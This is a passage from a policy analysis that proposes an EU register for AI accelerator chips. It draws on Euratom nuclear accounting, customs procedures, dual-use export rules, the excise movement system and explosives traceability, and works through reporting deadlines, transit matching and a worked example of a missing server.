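N is the number of accelerators the register should contain, ΣB is the sum of the book inventories, and T is the number that senders have booked out but receivers have not yet booked in. A shipment within the EU lowers ΣB and raises T by the same number, and its receipt raises ΣB and lowers T. N therefore changes only when accelerators enter or leave the EU, or when somebody makes or destroys one. Euratom's balance form has no line for T, so T illustrates what a chip register could add.

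T would also give the register a list of every accelerator in transit and the date it left. Without this list, a dealer could leave servers with a freight forwarder for months as "temporary storage", and the servers would not appear in anyone's account.

### Matching reports by serial number

The IAEA calls the pairing of shipments with receipts "transit matching". Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues (2019), in *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype*, built a small working model of it at a US government laboratory. Their software treats two records as a possible pair only if the batch name, the element and the area codes fit together. Each possible pair starts with a score of 1, and the software subtracts penalties for differences in weight, number of items and date, initially allowing gaps of up to 60 days between dates. Pairs with a high score count as matches, and those with a lower score count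 as partial matches, which stay open until somebody clarifies them.

Uranium needs this kind of scoring because two sets of scales rarely agree exactly and a receiver may split or combine batches. Serial numbers remove most of this difficulty for chips. If 1,024 accelerators arrive in four deliveries of 256, each of the 1,024 serial numbers can still be marked in the register as found or missing.

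A chip register could work like this:

1. The sender reports the serial numbers, the receiver's account area and an expected arrival date. Euratom's form has no field for the last of these, but without it nobody can say when a consignment is late.
2. The software checks that every accelerator is in the sender's account and that the receiver's account is open. (One exercise at the meeting that Gilligan and colleagues describe involved an export to a facility that had already been decommissioned.)
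3. It moves the accelerators from the sender's account to the transit list.
4. The receiver reports the serial numbers it has found in the delivery. The software looks for each one on the transit list and, if the area codes agree, adds the accelerator to the receiver's account.
5. If a number matches but another detail does not, the software sends a query to both parties.
6. A few days after the expected arrival date, a member of staff starts work on whatever is left.

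That person has to sort the leftovers into four groups:

| Finding | What happened | Evidence | How the entry closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The accelerator is still with a carrier or in temporary storage | The carrier's latest receipt | The receiver books it in when it arrives |
| Misreported | It never left, or someone recorded the wrong number | Fresh counts at both ends | Whoever made the mistake corrects it |
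| Refused | The receiver turned it away | A signed refusal and a receipt for the return journey | The sender books it back in |
| Missing | Nobody can find it | A special report and, for theft, a police report | It stays on the register, marked as missing |

Some unmatched records will be receipts with no shipment report. If a holder reports receiving an accelerator that the register lists elsewhere, the last owner most likely forgot to report the sale, but the accelerator could also be stolen.

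A chip holder receiving a shipment should copy the consignment number, which helps the software find the right shipment, but read the serial numbers from the goods themselves. If the holder copied the serial numbers from the packing list, its record would match the shipper's even if nobody had opened a crate. The register should therefore depart from nuclear practice, in which the receiver of uranium enters the shipper's weight and records the difference on another line.

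A warehouse worker can scan the labels on 128 chassis in an afternoon, which is enough for a provisional match. Confirming that each chassis contains the right eight accelerators would have to wait until the servers are running.

Double reporting also works only if the two reports are independent. A cloud company that moves servers from its Amsterdam site to its Madrid site would write both reports, and two companies could agree to lie. In either case, the reports could match even if the servers had gone somewhere else, and only a visit or some technical check of the chips' location could reveal the discrepancy.

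### How often nuclear reports fail to match

No failure rate for Euratom's matching appears to be public, but there is one for the IAEA's. According to Gilligan and colleagues, operators and governments were reporting about 900,000 nuclear transactions a year in 2016, of which about 500,000 were transfers. The IAEA's software could automatically match about 95% of domestic transfers but only 25% of foreign ones. Staff had to examine the rest by hand, which meant more than 25,000 transfers a year, since 5% would have been left over even if all of them had been domestic. Frazar and colleagues repeated these percentages in 2019, but they were citing earlier work, so their paper is not evidence of how the system has performed since.

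An unmatched report seldom means that uranium is missing. Reports of foreign transfers often fail to match because the two countries report differently. The nuclear-weapon states report some of their transfers voluntarily, so one party may report a transfer when the other does not. The receiver may also give a batch a different name from the one the shipper used. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015), in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names*, found that the IAEA's encouragement to receivers to repeat the shipper's name had "varying levels of success". They suggested also using the numbers on the containers to match reports. Euratom's format has an optional field for the container number.

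Other discrepancies come from measurement. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) describes statistically significant gaps or trends in the accounts of 21 material balance areas that handled nuclear material in bulk. The IAEA treated these as evidence of bias, poor measurement or poor accounting practice, and found no sign that anyone had diverted material. Explaining such differences can take a long time, even in a country with decades of experience. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR (2025), was still helping the IAEA to understand why records at UK sites differed from the accounting reports.

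An EU chip register should do better than the IAEA does with foreign transfers, because both parties would have to report in the same format to the same authority. The 95% rate is a more reasonable starting point, and serial numbers might improve on it. If the register recorded 100,000 transfers a year, staff would still have 5,000 cases to examine at the 95% rate, or about 20 every working day, compared with 300 a day at the foreign rate.

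The delays add up when nobody deals with these cases. Gilligan and colleagues describe nuclear transfers that stay unmatched for months, years or even decades, and note that older cases are harder to resolve. They recommend a named contact in each authority, regular training for the people who write the reports, and checks on domestic transfers before the reports go to the IAEA. The same problems and remedies would apply to chip transfers.

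### A server goes missing

Suppose a Dutch holder with 5,000 accelerators sells 1,024 of them, in 128 servers, to a Polish holder that already has 2,000. The servers leave on 3 March, but the buyer's new server room isn't ready, so a freight forwarder stores the crates near Łódź. The shipment reaches the buyer on 2 April with one crate missing.

| Accelerators | 2 March | 3 March | 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
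| Dutch account | 5,000 | 3,976 | 3,976 |
| In transit | 0 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Polish account | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,016 |
| Total | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |

The columns show when the entries take effect, but on Euratom's reporting schedule the register may not receive them until much later. The Dutch holder can report the March shipment as late as 15 April, 43 days after dispatch and 13 days after the other servers arrived. The Polish holder can report the April receipt as late as 15 May, 73 days after dispatch. If the servers had arrived two days earlier, on 31 March, both reports would have been due on 15 April.

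Until the receipt arrives, the register would show 1,024 accelerators in transit, just as it would if thieves had taken the whole consignment. Once the receipt arrives, the software would match 1,016 serial numbers and leave the other eight, all from the same server, for a member of staff to investigate.

The carriers' receipts should quickly narrow down where the server went missing. If the forwarder signed for 128 crates on 5 March and the next driver for 127 on 2 April, the server disappeared from the warehouse. If both signed for 128, it more likely disappeared on the last leg of the journey. If the first driver collected only 127 in the Netherlands, it may still be on the seller's premises.

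A server with eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so an honest buyer who found one missing from a delivery would probably complain that day rather than wait until May. Under a rule like Article 17, the buyer would also have to tell the authority. The register could therefore list the server as missing almost two weeks before the deadline for reporting that it had been shipped.

A careless buyer might copy all 1,024 serial numbers from the packing list. The reports would then match, and nobody would notice the eight missing accelerators until the next stocktaking, which could be more than a year away.

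The long deadlines would be most useful to a buyer who wanted to hide where the accelerators went. Suppose the Polish company exists only on paper, and its owner sends all 128 servers out of the EU in early March. The Dutch seller has reported the sale correctly, but the Polish company does not have to report anything until the middle of the month after the supposed arrival, and by then it may be unreachable.

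### The price of faster reporting

Monthly reports may be adequate for reactor fuel, which needs a lot of further processing before anyone could use it in a weapon. An accelerator is useful as soon as somebody plugs it in. These are the latest reporting dates for the same consignment under Euratom's rule and two faster, invented ones, assuming that 3 March is a Monday and weeks end on Sunday:

| Rule | Shipment reported by | Receipt reported by |
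|---|---|---|
| Within 15 days of the month's end | 15 April (day 43) | 15 May (day 73) |
| Within three days of the week's end | 12 March (day 9) | 9 April (day 37) |
| Within one day of each movement | 4 March (day 1) | 3 April (day 31) |

With one-day reporting and an expected arrival date, the register's staff could start asking about an overdue consignment within days. If the Dutch seller had given 5 March as the arrival date, staff could have called the Polish buyer the following week and either learned about the forwarder or discovered that the buyer could not be found.

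Faster reporting might cost less than it seems. A distributor with 5,000 movements a year has to record them all whether it sends 12 monthly reports or about 250 daily ones. If its warehouse software produces the reports, the extra work is small. A company with four movements a year might even save time, since monthly reporting would require 12 reports, at least eight of which would list no movements. The expense would fall mainly on firms between these extremes that move chips regularly but still keep their records in spreadsheets.

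The better objection is that a one-day deadline would make reports less accurate. Gilligan and colleagues conclude that inaccurate reports, rather than late ones, are the main cause of delay in the IAEA's matching. A clerk with one day to report has less time to notice a wrong digit, so the register would receive more corrections. It would also sometimes receive the report of a receipt before the report of the corresponding shipment, and would have to wait before treating the missing report as suspicious.

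Accuracy depends less on human patience when a scanner reads the numbers and the software immediately rejects impossible entries. A reasonable compromise would be for the holder to report each movement within a day or two and confirm the closing balance once a month. The movement reports would keep the register up to date, and the monthly confirmation would give the holder a chance to find its own mistakes.

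None of this needs a blockchain (a shared record that is very hard to alter without anyone noticing), although several nuclear researchers have tried one. Frazar and colleagues identified three possible benefits from their prototype: immediate matching, a score to help inspectors decide where to look, and a tamper-proof history. They say ordinary automated software can provide the first two.

### Who may see the data

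A complete register would be commercially sensitive. Deliveries to a cloud company would show how fast it was expanding, and a distributor's shipments would identify its customers. The list of chips in transit would be even more sensitive, because thieves could use it to target shipments.

The European Commission must apply its own security rules to everything it receives under the Euratom regulation, and operators must also meet their member state's requirements when they send the data. According to a recital, the Commission should "make every effort" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The Commission may pass the information to the IAEA, but the regulation gives the public no right of access. When the Commission revised the regulation, it consulted operators and national authorities but held no public consultation, giving the sensitivity of safeguards information as one reason.

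The 2005 guidelines allow operators to keep particularly sensitive design details under seal at the installation, where inspectors can consult them. A chip holder could likewise keep its map of racks and network connections on site, and the register would record only which accelerators are in the account area.

Frazar and colleagues proposed that all participants in their nuclear prototype see which area had submitted a record, on what date, and whether it had matched. Only the IAEA and particular national authorities would see weights and other details. They couldn't make this work because the software they had chosen could find matches only if every national authority could read the others' records. Another prototype, *SLAFKA*, put more emphasis on access control, according to *Review of Blockchain-Based Approaches to Spent Fuel Management in Nuclear Power Plants* (2025). Finland's nuclear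 regulator developed *SLAFKA* with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, an American think tank.

A central register avoids the problem, because only its staff need to see both reports. An illustrative set of permissions for chips might be:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| Holder | Its own accounts, and whether each of its consignments has matched |
| National authority | Accounts on its territory, and the status of consignments entering or leaving it |
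| Central register | Both reports in full |
| Public | EU totals, published after a delay |

Even national totals can reveal confidential information. If a small member state has only one large data centre, its total for accelerators is nearly the same as the figure for one company. Statistical offices commonly withhold figures based on very few firms, and the same practice could apply to the register.

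The central staff would be the remaining weakness, since any of them could tell a friend what a competitor has in stock or tell a thief what a lorry is carrying. The register could limit each official to the cases assigned to them and log every search. Records of current consignments probably need the tightest restrictions, because they are most useful to a thief before the servers arrive.

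## Where a border crossing is still recorded

Nuclear operators normally report a transfer within the EU only after it has happened. But they must also give the European Commission advance notification, before anyone packs or unpacks the goods, if a larger quantity will move between Euratom and a third country or between France and another member state.

### Notice before packing and unpacking

Under Article 23 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation, a sender must give notice if a consignment exceeds one effective kilogram. The actual weight depends heavily on the material:

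| Material | Weight equal to one effective kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 90% | 1.23 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 625 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes |

The invented Dutch plant's shipment of 350 kg at 4% comes to 0.56 effective kilograms, so the plant could send it to a French customer without notifying the Commission. A second such shipment to France within 12 months would bring the total to 1.12, and the plant would have to give notice, because the rule also covers installations whose transfers to the same state exceed, "or may exceed", one effective kilogram in any 12 months. A plant with a contract for two such shipments should presumably notify the Commission of both. Without the 12-month rule, an operator could avoid notification by splitting its shipments.

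The sender gives notice once the contract is settled, and the notice must reach the Commission at least eight working days before packing. For the plant to pack on Thursday 18 June 2026, its notice would have to arrive by Monday 8 June. Article 24 puts a similar duty on the receiver, whose notice must arrive by the day of delivery and at least five working days before unpacking. A French customer that gave notice only on the day of delivery, Monday 22 June, would have to leave the containers closed until 29 June.

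When nuclear material moves between France and another member state, both the sender and the receiver give notice. For an export to Brazil, only the sender does, because Euratom's rules don't bind the Brazilian customer. Operators must report any change of date without delay. Waste and ores are exempt.

The deadlines depend on packing and unpacking because that is when an inspector can measure the material or seal its container. In transit, an inspector would have to rely mostly on seals and paperwork. The same is true of accelerators in transit, because software can read their identifiers only while the server is running.

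### "The States" and "the Community"

The France line comes from the Community's 1973 agreement with the IAEA. The Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *1973 Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (1973), defines "the States" as the Community's members without nuclear weapons. There were seven then and there are 26 now. "The Community" means both Euratom as a legal body and the territory its treaty covers, which includes France. Uranium sent from the Netherlands to France therefore leaves the States but stays in the Community.

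The difference matters to the IAEA because France may lawfully have nuclear weapons, and its separate agreement doesn't put all of its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Article 92 of the 1973 agreement requires the Community to notify the IAEA of planned transfers "out of the States" above one effective kilogram. Articles 93 and 96 then allow the IAEA to inspect the material before it leaves the States, or when someone unpacks it after it enters them, "except for transfers within the Community". For a large shipment from the Netherlands, the rules work out like this:

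| Destination | Leaves the States | Leaves the Community | The Community notifies the IAEA | The IAEA may inspect before dispatch under Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | No | No | No | No |
| France | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These inspections take place where workers pack or unpack the material and do not involve stopping lorries. The exception is also fairly narrow, since the IAEA can still make routine inspections at the Dutch plant and investigate differences between the shipper's and receiver's figures. The wording also seems to let it seal a consignment bound for France. Even when it may inspect a consignment before dispatch, it may not delay the shipment.

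The articles give no reason for the exception. The most likely reason is that Euratom's own inspectors work at both ends of the journey, and the agreement says repeatedly that the parties should avoid unnecessary duplication. This explains the exception only partly, because the IAEA was supposed to check Euratom's findings independently. The result seems to be a compromise in which the IAEA is notified of a large shipment to France but leaves Euratom to inspect it.

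France can also take material out of Euratom's civil accounts, without the material leaving the EU, by assigning it to defence. Article 39 of the European Commission's regulation exempts material and installations that France has assigned to defence from the reporting rules.

### The rules for nuclear equipment

AI chips are equipment, so the closest nuclear precedent may be the rules for nuclear equipment rather than those for uranium. The Additional Protocol, which widened the IAEA's access to information, also covers equipment that a state could use to produce nuclear material. The list in the European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement* (1999) includes reactors, their pressure vessels, and lasers designed to separate uranium isotopes.

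Article 2.a.(ix) of the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2005) requires each state to report every export of listed equipment "out of the Community", including the item's identity, the quantity, the date and where the buyer intends to use it. For transfers between member states, such as a pressure vessel sent from the Netherlands to Spain, an annex at the end of the protocol requires each state to give the IAEA corresponding information, and to confirm receipts if the IAEA asks. The IAEA's *Protocole additionnel à l'Accord* (2005), the French version, has a similar rule for equipment moving between France and the member states without nuclear weapons.

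Member states therefore already report some equipment that moves within the single market, and free movement of goods hasn't prevented it. This is encouraging for a chip register, but the equipment rule is much weaker than the accounting for uranium:

- Governments report, not the companies that hold the equipment, although a state may hand the job to the Commission.
- The receiving state says nothing unless the IAEA asks, and then has 60 days to reply.
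- Nobody keeps a running balance, so there is no book inventory to compare with a count.
- A sale from Amsterdam to Rotterdam goes unreported because the equipment stays in one state.

Copying this for chips would bring internal borders back into the system. It would also be slow, since states have 60 days after the end of each quarter to report that quarter's exports. In the earlier example, 128 servers left the Netherlands for Poland on 3 March. Under the equipment rule, the Dutch government could report them as late as 30 May, 88 days after dispatch. Euratom's monthly rule for operators would allow 43 days.

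The Commission seems to have considered a stronger system. The table of contents of the European Commission's *Verordnung (Euratom) XXXX/YY der Kommission vom […] über die Anwendung der Euratom-Sicherungsmaßnahmen*, a German-language draft of the current regulation, lists forms for notifying transfers of nuclear equipment, technology and non-nuclear material. The final regulation has no such forms and, according to one of its recitals, covers only nuclear material. So central accounts of material and government reports on equipment each have a precedent, but Euratom's current regulation doesn't combine them. A register in which companies account for every accelerator would go further than Euratom does for reactors.

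### Opening an account on import

For most accelerators, the account would open at the outer border, where an importer already has to file a declaration. Customs data would fill in only part of the first entry:

| The register needs | Customs would normally have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The holder | The importer's EORI number, an identifier valid throughout the EU | The final customer, if the importer is a distributor |
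| The type of accelerator | A commodity code and a description | Serial numbers and often the model |
| The quantity | Weight and number of packages | The number of accelerators in each server |
| The place | The location at clearance and the member state of destination | The building where the servers will run |
| A reference | The declaration's movement reference number | Nothing |

The commodity code also depends on the form in which a chip is shipped. A loose processor normally comes under heading 8542, a computer board under 8473 and a complete server under 8471, which also covers laptops. Customs officers have little financial reason to look more closely, because computers and chips enter the EU free of duty under a World Trade Organization agreement, and businesses can usually reclaim the import VAT.

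The importer would have to supply the rest. For example, it could send the register a list of serial numbers before the goods arrive and receive an entry number to put on the customs declaration. If the number were missing or invalid, customs would hold the consignment. The EU's customs single window already checks some documents, such as health certificates for animals, against other EU databases. Importers of laptops could enter a code meaning "no registrable accelerators", much as exporters now enter Y901 to declare that their goods are not on the EU's dual-use list.

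An entry number would show that the importer had made a specific statement that someone could check later, though it wouldn't prove that the crates contained the listed chips.

### Cleared in one state, used in another

Suppose an importer clears 1,024 accelerators at Rotterdam and sends them straight to a data centre in Warsaw. If the register automatically opened a Dutch account, it would show them as Dutch stock even though no Dutch company had unpacked them. It would be better to put them on the transit list at clearance, with the importer as the responsible company and Warsaw as the destination. The EU total would rise by 1,024 immediately, and it wouldn't change when the Polish holder booked the accelerators in on arrival.

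Several customs procedures separate the paperwork from the goods, so the register couldn't simply assume that chips are in the country where someone declared them:

- With centralised clearance, an authorised company can file its declaration in one member state while the goods are in another.
- In a customs warehouse, goods can stay for months before anyone releases them for use in the EU, or the owner can send them abroad again.
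- Under "procedure 42", an importer pays no import VAT in the country of arrival if it is supplying the goods to a business in another member state.

Procedure 42 is unusually helpful because the importer has to give the VAT number of its customer in the other member state. For the Warsaw consignment, Dutch customs would then have a record of the Polish buyer. The register could check the destination on its transit list against that record, but only for the first journey after import.

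Accelerators in a customs warehouse are physically in the EU but not yet free to circulate there. Counting them in the register from arrival, with a label showing that customs hasn't released them, seems safer than leaving them out, because they can be stolen whatever their customs status. Including them would make the register larger, especially at ports that handle a lot of onward trade.

### Closing an account on export

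Customs already checks exports in two places, much as Euratom compares shippers' and receivers' reports. For example, an exporter in Poland files its declaration with a Polish customs office. If the goods leave by ship from Hamburg, German customs confirms their exit electronically, and the Polish office closes the case.

The register should wait for that confirmation before lowering the EU total. If the Polish holder in the earlier example exported 64 of its 3,016 accelerators, its account would fall to 2,952 when the lorry left, and the 64 would move to the transit list. The EU total would fall from 7,000 to 6,936 only when customs in Hamburg confirmed the exit. If the driver went to Munich instead, the 64 chips would stay on the list and someone would have to ask about them.

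When no exit confirmation arrives, the customs office of export can start an enquiry 90 days after it released the goods, and it can cancel the declaration after 150 days. These limits allow for slow shipping and faulty messages. A register that records an expected exit date could allow enquiries to start much sooner.

Northern Ireland is an exception. It is part of the United Kingdom, but EU customs rules for goods still apply there, so a lorry can take servers from Dublin to Belfast without a customs declaration. Uranium on the same road would be going to a third country, because the whole of the United Kingdom has left Euratom. An EU chip register would need either reports from companies in Northern Ireland or a special export notice for chips sent there.

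### The EU's dual-use regulation

Exporters of some accelerators also need permission under Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation. Its background is in weapons control, and one recital refers to a 2004 UN Security Council resolution that requires all states to control equipment related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Annex I lists the goods that need an authorisation before they leave the EU's customs territory. For many of them, an EU-wide general authorisation covers exports to close partners such as Switzerland, Japan and the United States, so the exporter doesn't need an individual licence.

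Annex I has no specific entry for AI accelerators. The long-standing entry for computers, 4A003, uses a measure called adjusted peak performance, which counts calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long. Scientists need this precision for simulations, but developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. To find a computer's score, the exporter multiplies each processor's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for a "vector" processor or 0.3 for any other, then adds the results. The threshold in recent versions of Annex I is 70.

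This produces an odd result for two eight-accelerator servers from Nvidia:

| Server | Trillion 64-bit operations per second | Score at 0.3 | Score at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | about 272 | about 82 | about 245 |
| Eight B300s | about 10 | about 3 | about 9 |

The newer B300 is more than twice as fast as the H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, but Nvidia gave up most of the 64-bit speed. Whichever multiplier applies, the H100 server is above the threshold of 70 and the B300 server is far below it. A single H100 board would also fall below the threshold, although a companion entry covers some boards designed to be combined into a more powerful computer.

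The Commission's 2025 update added entries for advanced computing circuits and assemblies, such as field-programmable devices, which buyers can reconfigure after manufacture. An accelerator that isn't covered by the older entry might still meet the technical limits in a newer one, so exporters have to check each model. The Commission revises the list regularly, so a server's status can change after it is installed. A register would do better to use its own definition of an accelerator and record the dual-use classification separately, with the date.

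### When an internal transfer needs a licence

Most dual-use goods can move between member states without authorisation. Article 11 of the dual-use regulation makes two exceptions.

A company always needs authorisation to move goods listed in Annex IV, a much shorter list of the most sensitive items. These include stealth technology, some missile technology and most of the nuclear category, such as reactors, uranium-enrichment equipment, separated plutonium and uranium enriched to more than 20%. A gas centrifuge going from the Netherlands to Germany therefore needs a licence beforehand, and the government later reports the move to the IAEA. AI accelerators are not in Annex IV.

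Requiring a licence to move AI chips between member states would create a record of those transfers, but it would be a clumsy way to build a register. Licensing every routine delivery would slow trade, and broader licences covering many deliveries would give the authorities less information about each one. Moves within a country would still go unrecorded.

The other exception covers goods that are only passing through a second member state. Suppose the Dutch seller of the 128 H100 servers knows that its Polish customer will send them on to Kazakhstan. The Netherlands may require a licence for the journey to Poland if three conditions hold:

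1. The seller or the Dutch authority knows that the final destination is outside the EU.
2. A direct export from the Netherlands would need a licence, and no general or global authorisation covers it.
3. Nobody will process the goods in Poland.

This lets a member state stop an exporter from avoiding its licensing office by going through a neighbour. But it depends on what somebody knows at the time. In the earlier example of the Polish shell company, the Dutch seller honestly believed that the servers would stay in Warsaw, so it would have had no reason to apply for a licence. Each state also chooses whether to use this power.

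For every internal transfer of Annex I goods, commercial documents such as contracts, order confirmations, invoices and dispatch notes must state clearly that the goods are subject to controls if they leave the EU. Companies must keep records of these transfers for at least three years and produce them on request. The buyer sees the warning, but no authority automatically gets a copy. A chip register could build on this with little extra work by having the seller add its consignment number to the same line of the invoice.

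A member state may also require companies to give it additional information about transfers of listed encryption products to other member states. Some servers may come under this category because of their security features. The provision does not create an EU register, but it is another sign that single-market rules can accommodate information requirements for sensitive equipment. The regulation rules out checks at internal frontiers, so officials must make any inspections as part of their normal controls elsewhere.

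### Which internal crossings deserve notice

A chip moving from the Netherlands to Poland doesn't seem to need advance notice just for crossing a border, because both holders would report to the same register under the same rules. The France line exists because the rules change there, so the question for chips is where an accelerator might move outside the register's coverage while still in the EU.

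Defence is the obvious case. EU law allows every member state to withhold information that it considers essential to its security, so a chip register could face 27 defence exemptions instead of France's one. Unless defence ministries give some notice of the chips they take over, a company could explain any missing accelerator by saying that the army had it. Article 14 of the 1973 agreement is a useful model. It covers a state without nuclear weapons that wants to use nuclear material for a permitted military purpose. According to the Centre for International Law's text, the IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of such material but gets no classified information about the activity. A defence ministry could likewise confirm the serial numbers of the chips it had taken over without saying where they were or how they were used.

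Companies should also give notice of transfers when they know the chips are going on to a destination outside the EU. They would already have to consider the dual-use rules, and early notice would let the register cover the whole journey instead of stopping at the second member state.

Large deliveries to new holders are a harder case. Someone could use the extra days to check that the buyer exists and that its building has enough power for the servers, which might have exposed the Polish shell company. But most new customers are honest, and a low threshold would cover many of them. A rule could require notice when a holder with less than a year of accounts is due to receive more than 1,000 H100-equivalents within 12 months. The Polish company's 1,024 H100s would exceed that threshold even if they were split across several consignments.

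Advance notice is useful only if somebody can act on it. The IAEA has inspectors who can visit before nuclear material is packed for shipment. A chip register with no inspectors and nobody to call the buyer would only receive the same information a few days earlier.

There is also little reason to copy the five-day wait before unpacking. At about $250,000 each, the 128 servers are worth about $32 million. If they lose their value evenly over five years, each week in crates costs the owner about $120,000. A check before packing would cost much less, because the seller could read the chips' identifiers while the buyer was still preparing its server room.

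## How the EU follows other goods without customs, and how traders have evaded it

The EU follows some other goods across its internal borders without customs posts. A Spanish distillery that sends untaxed brandy to a German warehouse has to open a record in the EU's electronic excise system before the lorry leaves. A quarry firm that buys explosives in another member state needs official approval first, and since May 2026 companies have had to use an EU-wide platform to ship hazardous waste between member states. The excise system is a better guide than Euratom to what could go wrong with a chip register, because it deals with far more companies and some of them profit from cheating.

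### Alcohol, tobacco and fuel

Excise duty is a tax on particular goods, mainly alcohol, tobacco and fuel. The country where the goods are consumed is supposed to collect it, so a producer can send them to another member state untaxed, as long as they travel between authorised places such as tax warehouses. If a lorry-load of cigarettes is diverted unnoticed, the treasury may lose more in duty than the cigarettes cost to make.

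The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2020/262* (2020) sets the rules, and the Excise Movement and Control System (EMCS) carries the messages. According to the European Commission, more than 190,000 businesses use it. A normal movement goes like this:

1. The sender submits a draft electronic document to the tax authority in its own member state. In Ireland it can do so at most seven days before dispatch, according to Revenue, the Irish tax authority.
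2. The authority's software looks up the sender and the receiver in SEED, a European register of authorised traders that also lists the goods each may handle. If everything is valid, the authority issues a unique reference code.
3. The goods leave. The driver carries the code and must give it to any official who asks.
4. The authority passes the document to its counterpart in the destination country, which forwards it to the receiver.
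5. The receiver has five working days after delivery to submit a report of receipt, which should mention any shortage or excess.
6. The report travels back through both authorities to the sender, who can then recover its financial guarantee.

The sender opens the record and the receiver closes it. The rules also cover movements within one member state, although governments may relax some requirements there.

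The 128 AI servers in the earlier example left the Netherlands on 3 March and reached their Polish buyer on 2 April, one crate short. If the shipment had been brandy, the Dutch authorities would have had a record of it before the lorry left, and the buyer would have had to report the shortage by 9 April. If it had been nuclear material, Euratom's rules would have required the sender to report by 15 April and the receiver by 15 May.

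The guarantee covers the duty at risk during the journey and is valid throughout the EU. The sender normally provides it, but a member state may let the carrier, the owner or the receiver do so instead.

### When nobody confirms delivery

If no receipt arrives, the sender has four months from the start of the journey to prove that the goods reached their destination or to show where they went missing. After that, the law treats them as having left the system in the country of dispatch on the day they set off, and the duty is due there. A guarantor who didn't know about the problem gets a further month. If someone establishes within three years that the goods actually went missing in another member state, that state collects the duty and the first one refunds it.

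The guarantor is liable for the money, as is anyone who took part in the irregular departure and knew, or should reasonably have known, that it was irregular. Liability is "joint and several", meaning the authority can demand the whole sum from any one of them.

These rules give the sender a strong reason to chase a missing receipt, but they don't ensure that an official will. In *HMRC v Logfret UK Ltd*, a case from when Britain still used EMCS, a tax officer noticed in May 2014 that several movements from one warehouse had no report of receipt. One had left in August 2011, so the system had held an open record of it for two years and nine months. HMRC, the British tax authority, then told Logfret that it owed £135,561.72 in duty on three movements, and a tribunal eventually allowed HMRC's appeal. The rule on non-arrival gave HMRC somebody to pursue, but by then there was little chance of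 finding the goods.

### How well the excise system works

The European Commission's *On the REFIT evaluation of Directive 2008/118/EC* (2017) found that 98.1% of excise movements had completed normally. The system recorded more than 13.6 million movements between January 2010 and May 2015, so about 258,000 did not complete normally, or roughly 48,000 a year. At the same rate, a chip register with 100,000 transfers a year would have 1,900 cases to look into, about eight every working day. With the IAEA's 95% rate for matching domestic nuclear transfers, it would have 20 a day. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, but the comparison suggests that linking the receipt to an existing record avoids many of the mismatches that arise when two companies report separately.

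The electronic system also saved officials time. Czech officials spent 10 minutes on each movement, down from 30 with paper documents, and Hungary reported a drop from two hours to six minutes. Poland still took three to five hours to process a consignment of alcohol. Traders were less enthusiastic. Of the 228 who answered a survey, 41% said their costs had fallen and 30% said their costs had risen. The European Commission thought large firms had probably gained more than small ones.

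National authorities complained about several gaps:

- Five member states wanted the system to record when journeys start and end, and to check automatically whether they take too long.
- Others said that it did not check vehicle registration plates or record the route.
- Four reported fictitious movements, including the use of one document for several loads.

The last trick is to obtain one valid code and send out three identical lorries with it. If police stop any one of them, the driver shows the code and the paperwork looks correct. The sender risks being caught if police stop two. A list of serial numbers would make this much harder with accelerators, because the second lorry's chips wouldn't be on it. The list would not help if a complicit receiver confirmed a load that never arrived.

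Nobody can amend an excise document after the authority has issued its code, although the sender can name a new destination. The rule is meant to prevent fraud, but it also stops clerks from fixing typing errors. Euratom allows corrections but keeps the wrong entry on file beside its replacement, which seems better for a chip register.

The evaluation concluded that most excise fraud takes place outside EMCS. The European Court of Auditors' *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU* (2026) describes one example, illegal cigarette factories, which national authorities have found in almost every member state. The EU has no traceability rules for the raw tobacco or the machines that these factories use, and in Romania the law allowed officials to auction seized machines without an effective check on what the buyers did with them. The Commission estimates that the illicit trade costs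 national and EU budgets €13 billion a year, a figure the auditors treat with caution.

A chip register could have the same weakness if it covered complete servers but not their parts. Somebody could import loose boards and assemble unregistered servers in the EU, which is another reason to count the chip package.

The auditors also looked at ten tobacco seizures in each of four member states to see whether officials had shared information with another country. They found cooperation in only 14 of the 40 cases. Officials had several communication systems and sometimes used the wrong one, so more software would not necessarily have helped.

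### Explosives: the buyer goes first

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/28/EU* (2014), a buyer of explosives must get approval from the authority in its own member state before the explosives are moved. The authority checks that the buyer has the right licences and issues a document that travels with the explosives. Any country along the route must also approve the transfer. Where a country requires special security measures, the buyer must also give the quantities, the route and the expected dates of departure and arrival. Where it doesn't, the authority can approve transfers for a fixed period.

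Under this rule, the Polish shell company in the earlier example would have had to present itself to the Polish authorities before the Dutch seller could ship anything. But the explosives directive is weaker on arrival. The buyer keeps a copy of the document and produces it on request, but the article on transfers contains no duty to report arrival, so if the lorry disappeared, the authorities would not be alerted by a missing receipt.

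The EU's explosives rules rely on marking. *Commission Directive 2008/43/EC* (2008) requires companies to keep data on explosives, including their unique identification, throughout the supply chain. Manufacturers and importers mark the explosives and each smallest packaging unit. Companies must keep the data for ten years after the explosives have been used or disposed of, even if the companies have gone out of business, and provide it to authorities on request. There is no central register, so an investigator who finds a stolen detonator has to trace its number from one company's records to the next.

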